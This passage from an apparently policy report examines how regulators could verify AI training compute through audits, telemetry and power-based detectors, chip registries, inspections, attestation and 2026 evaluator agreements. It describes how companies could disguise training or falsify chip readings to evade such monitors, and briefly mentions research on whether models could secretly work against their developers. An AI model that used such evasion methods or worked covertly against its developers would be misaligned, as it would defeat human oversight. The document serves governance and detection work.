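An audit would have to be very accurate to catch one such run, which would use less than 5% of the company's chip-hours for the year. An auditor who could account for only 95% of those hours might miss the run entirely. In a fleet five times as large, roughly the size of the one Meta's lab uses, a run would use less than 1% of a year's capacity, and idle or broken chips could easily explain a gap that small.

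An auditor could also estimate the compute from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. For a standard model, processing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 1 trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would have used about 1.02 × 10^26 operations.

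This estimate doesn't depend on hardware logs, so a company that wanted to hide a training run would have to falsify two kinds of record consistently. But the auditor would need to know the model's size and how much data it was trained on, both of which developers treat as trade secrets. The formula also leaves out abandoned attempts and fits reinforcement learning poorly.

### Recognising training from technical data

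Workload classification, by contrast, is meant to show what the chips were doing. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between machines and little internet traffic. A provider could check its customers' declarations against these signs.

Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 test by Weiss and colleagues in which software sorted AI workloads into ten types of model with 95% accuracy. The test did not measure whether the software could tell training from inference. Heim and colleagues give three reasons why the result may not carry over to frontier data centres. Researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, which probably made the software and data more uniform than in real use. The test covered few hardware arrangements. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could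 lead to a false report to a regulator. For example, if 10 of 1,000 large jobs are reportable, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would catch nine or ten of them but would also flag about 50 jobs that are not reportable.

In a newer study, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested for training directly, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across about 1,400 test runs on nine types of chip. It detected only 43–87% of training in the hardest cases, in which the researchers used knowledge of an earlier classifier to disguise the work. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once. That is encouraging for detecting frontier AI training, which needs many chips, although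 the tests used no more than eight at a time.

A company that owns its chips has another way to defeat this method. It controls the software that reports the readings, so it could send false ones. A cloud customer can disguise its work but can't alter the provider's readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore apply to in-house compute only if special hardware prevents the owner from falsifying the readings.

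A regulator could avoid relying on the owner's readings by bringing its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and used its readings to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. The four methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28–69%. An improved detector caught three of the four at least 99% of the time, and the fourth at least 98% of the time once the researchers added a rule designed for it. The drawback is that an auditor would need access to the hardware, and the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

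Nobody is likely to measure the power use of each of 200,000 chips separately. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead studies a single meter for a whole facility. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes their power use rise and fall. In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small experiments, disguises of this kind also required 93–267% more compute for the same result. These figures are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues had no power data from a real AI data centre to test their method on.

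Checking whether a company is doing what it declared may be easier than looking for every form of hidden training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that records the current one H200 draws during permitted work and then flags anything that looks different. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on 200,000 chips would send the regulator more than 20,000 false alarms an hour. The regulator would therefore have to combine the signals from many chips before acting.

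The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out an ordinary activity, the monitor may raise alarms constantly, which reveals the mistake. But if the company secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later fail to flag training without any sign of a fault, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

These methods are most useful in a data centre whose owner says it does no training. Meta openly trains models, so a regulator would learn little from detecting training on its main clusters. The regulator would need to know which chips worked on the same model and for how long. Records of traffic between machines could help, because chips that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job.

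### Reinforcement learning and internal use

Part of modern training looks much like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, which is inference, and software scores them before the developer adjusts the weights. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, writing the answers takes up most of the time. A monitor that looks for weight adjustments could therefore miss most of the training.

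*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes differences that might help distinguish reinforcement learning from serving users. Users' requests arrive in unpredictable bursts, while a developer launches reinforcement learning work in planned batches. Training also changes the model repeatedly, and the model that serves users usually stays the same for a long time, so regular transfers of new weights to the chips that generate answers might be a useful sign of training.

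Internal use removes some of these differences. A company might run thousands of copies of a model overnight to write code or test another model. Like training, this work comes in planned batches and involves few outside users. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of ordinary inference can produce a rhythm like that of training. The company may also later use the best answers to train its next model, though no sensor could have identified them as training data when the model wrote them.

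The total that a developer reports depends on which operations it counts. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text, then 4 × 10^25 to generate answers for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to adjust the weights. If the law counts the operations used to generate answers, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. If it does not, the total is 7 × 10^25. A company that supplies its own compute could leave those operations out without falsifying any record, so the law has to state which operations count.

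*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposed controls, warns that the line between training and inference may become unreliable as the two become more alike. Regulators may eventually have to rely more on total compute and on the company's own explanation of how it used that compute.

### What could replace an independent provider

No single measure does everything that an independent provider can do. The table compares seven substitutes.

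| Measure | What it can show | What it needs | In use by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who holds the chips, and the most compute they could supply | Reports of sales, transfers and disposals | Apparently no general registry |
| Outside audit of logs | Which jobs ran, and roughly how much compute each used | Complete logs and an independent auditor | No known legal requirement; Illinois's audits of safety frameworks begin in 2028 |
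| Inspection | Whether the chips and network match the company's report | A right of entry and technical staff | No known routine programme for AI training |
| Whistleblower protection | Runs or records that the company concealed | Legal protection and a safe channel to the regulator | Partly, in California |
| Separate compute unit | A second set of accounts | Separate managers, contracts and records | No known requirement for AI developers |
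| Licensing | Little by itself, but it can force a company to accept other checks | A law and an agency able to withdraw the licence | Apparently not for AI compute providers |
| Hardware attestation | A signed record of what the chips did | Hardware and software that the owner can't alter | Available for other purposes, but apparently not for reports to regulators |

A chip registry would give auditors a total to check the logs against. Sastry and colleagues list an international registry among their proposals, and Heim and colleagues suggest making companies report sales and transfers of advanced chips. If a company owned 200,000 H100s but showed its auditor logs for only 180,000, the other 20,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in less than six months. The auditor could discover the omission from the seller's records but not from the logs alone.

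An auditor with both lists could check that the jobs in the logs add up to the available chip-hours, and examine a random sample of jobs in detail. In case the company edits its logs before the audit, the law could require it to send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The regulator would learn nothing about the jobs from the code, but could later use it to check whether the logs had been changed. The fingerprints would not help if the company's software recorded false information from the start.

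Heim and colleagues suggest random spot checks for providers in general, and direct inspections for developers that own their data centres. Inspectors can count chips and follow the network cables to see whether two clusters could work on the same model. A visit reveals little about what the chips were doing a month earlier, so inspectors could leave power sensors behind, as long as the company couldn't tamper with them. There is no sign that federal officials have used their inspection powers under the Defense Production Act to check training runs.

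Employees may know things sensors can't record, such as why a team split a training run in two. *Certified Safe* recommends strengthening federal whistleblower protections before any system of government approval begins. California's SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers, but it doesn't require developers to report their chips, so an employee who knew about an undeclared cluster might have no violation to report.

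A recent dispute shows why employees may hesitate to speak even to outsiders their company has invited. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a whistleblower law would need to say clearly which disclosures about compute are lawful.

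Separating a firm's compute unit from its AI lab would recreate some of the records that an independent provider keeps. Meta, for example, could move its data centres into a subsidiary that has its own managers and charges the AI lab for every chip-hour. An auditor could then compare the subsidiary's invoices with the lab's logs. But Meta would still own both and could tell them to report the same false figure. Heim and colleagues point to bank supervision as a possible model for companies that are both provider and developer.

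Licensing would give firms more to lose by refusing. Heim and colleagues suggest that a compute provider that broke the rules could lose its operating licence or its access to the newest chips. Either penalty would hurt a frontier developer far more than a $1 million fine. The approval system proposed in *Certified Safe* would also include monitoring during training. Heim and colleagues warn that extra requirements could keep smaller companies out of the market, so a licence should probably be required only for very large clusters.

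Hardware attestation would do the most to reduce the need to trust the owner. A secure part of the chip would record certain facts about a job and sign the record with a secret key, so a regulator could detect a forgery. Rahman and Tajdari write that, for their monitoring system to work, the owner must be unable to alter the chip's readings, the chip must sign them before sending them, and the regulator must be able to confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

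Some of the technology exists. H100 chips have a protected area where a customer can process data without revealing it to the cloud company. It is harder to prove to a regulator how much compute a developer used to train a model, and in 2024 Heim and colleagues described work on this as less advanced. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, FlexHEG, a broader design for chips that enforce rules, was still at an early stage in April 2026. Companies also own large numbers of older chips without such features. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, identifies verification as the main bottleneck in all four regulatory scenarios it examines.

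For the next few years, a registry, regular audits and occasional inspections together look more practical than new hardware. They would not catch every false report, but a company filing one would have to keep its chip purchases, logs and physical equipment consistent with each other, which is much harder than changing one number on a form.

### The promises of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The article doesn't mention records of chips or training compute.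 An auditor could ask for these records, but nothing in the article suggests that a company would have to provide them.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is the most extensive of those reported. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish.

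Reuters does not list compute records among the things that METR can or can't see. If the risk assessment teams can see the logs of training jobs, METR may be able to see them too. But the ban on seeing the architecture is a problem for compute accounting, because an evaluator who doesn't know a model's size can't use it to estimate training compute.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The list doesn't mention compute records, although "monitoring systems" could be broad enough to include some. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues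 they fall short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The companies also choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator even though the two companies already run a joint business group. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. These conditions would seriously weaken an audit of compute, where a company could deny the auditor the logs that mattered.

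The evaluators also have a different job from a compute auditor. They study what a model can do and whether the company's safeguards work, and much of this doesn't require knowing how many operations went into training the model. A compute auditor has to reconcile chip purchases, logs and training totals, which is closer to financial auditing. A company could add this work to an evaluator's contract or hire a separate firm.

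The detailed agreements reported so far are with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose cloud providers keep their own records. An outside check on compute would add the most at Google, Meta and SpaceX. All three signed the White House accord, but it does not require them to open their compute logs.
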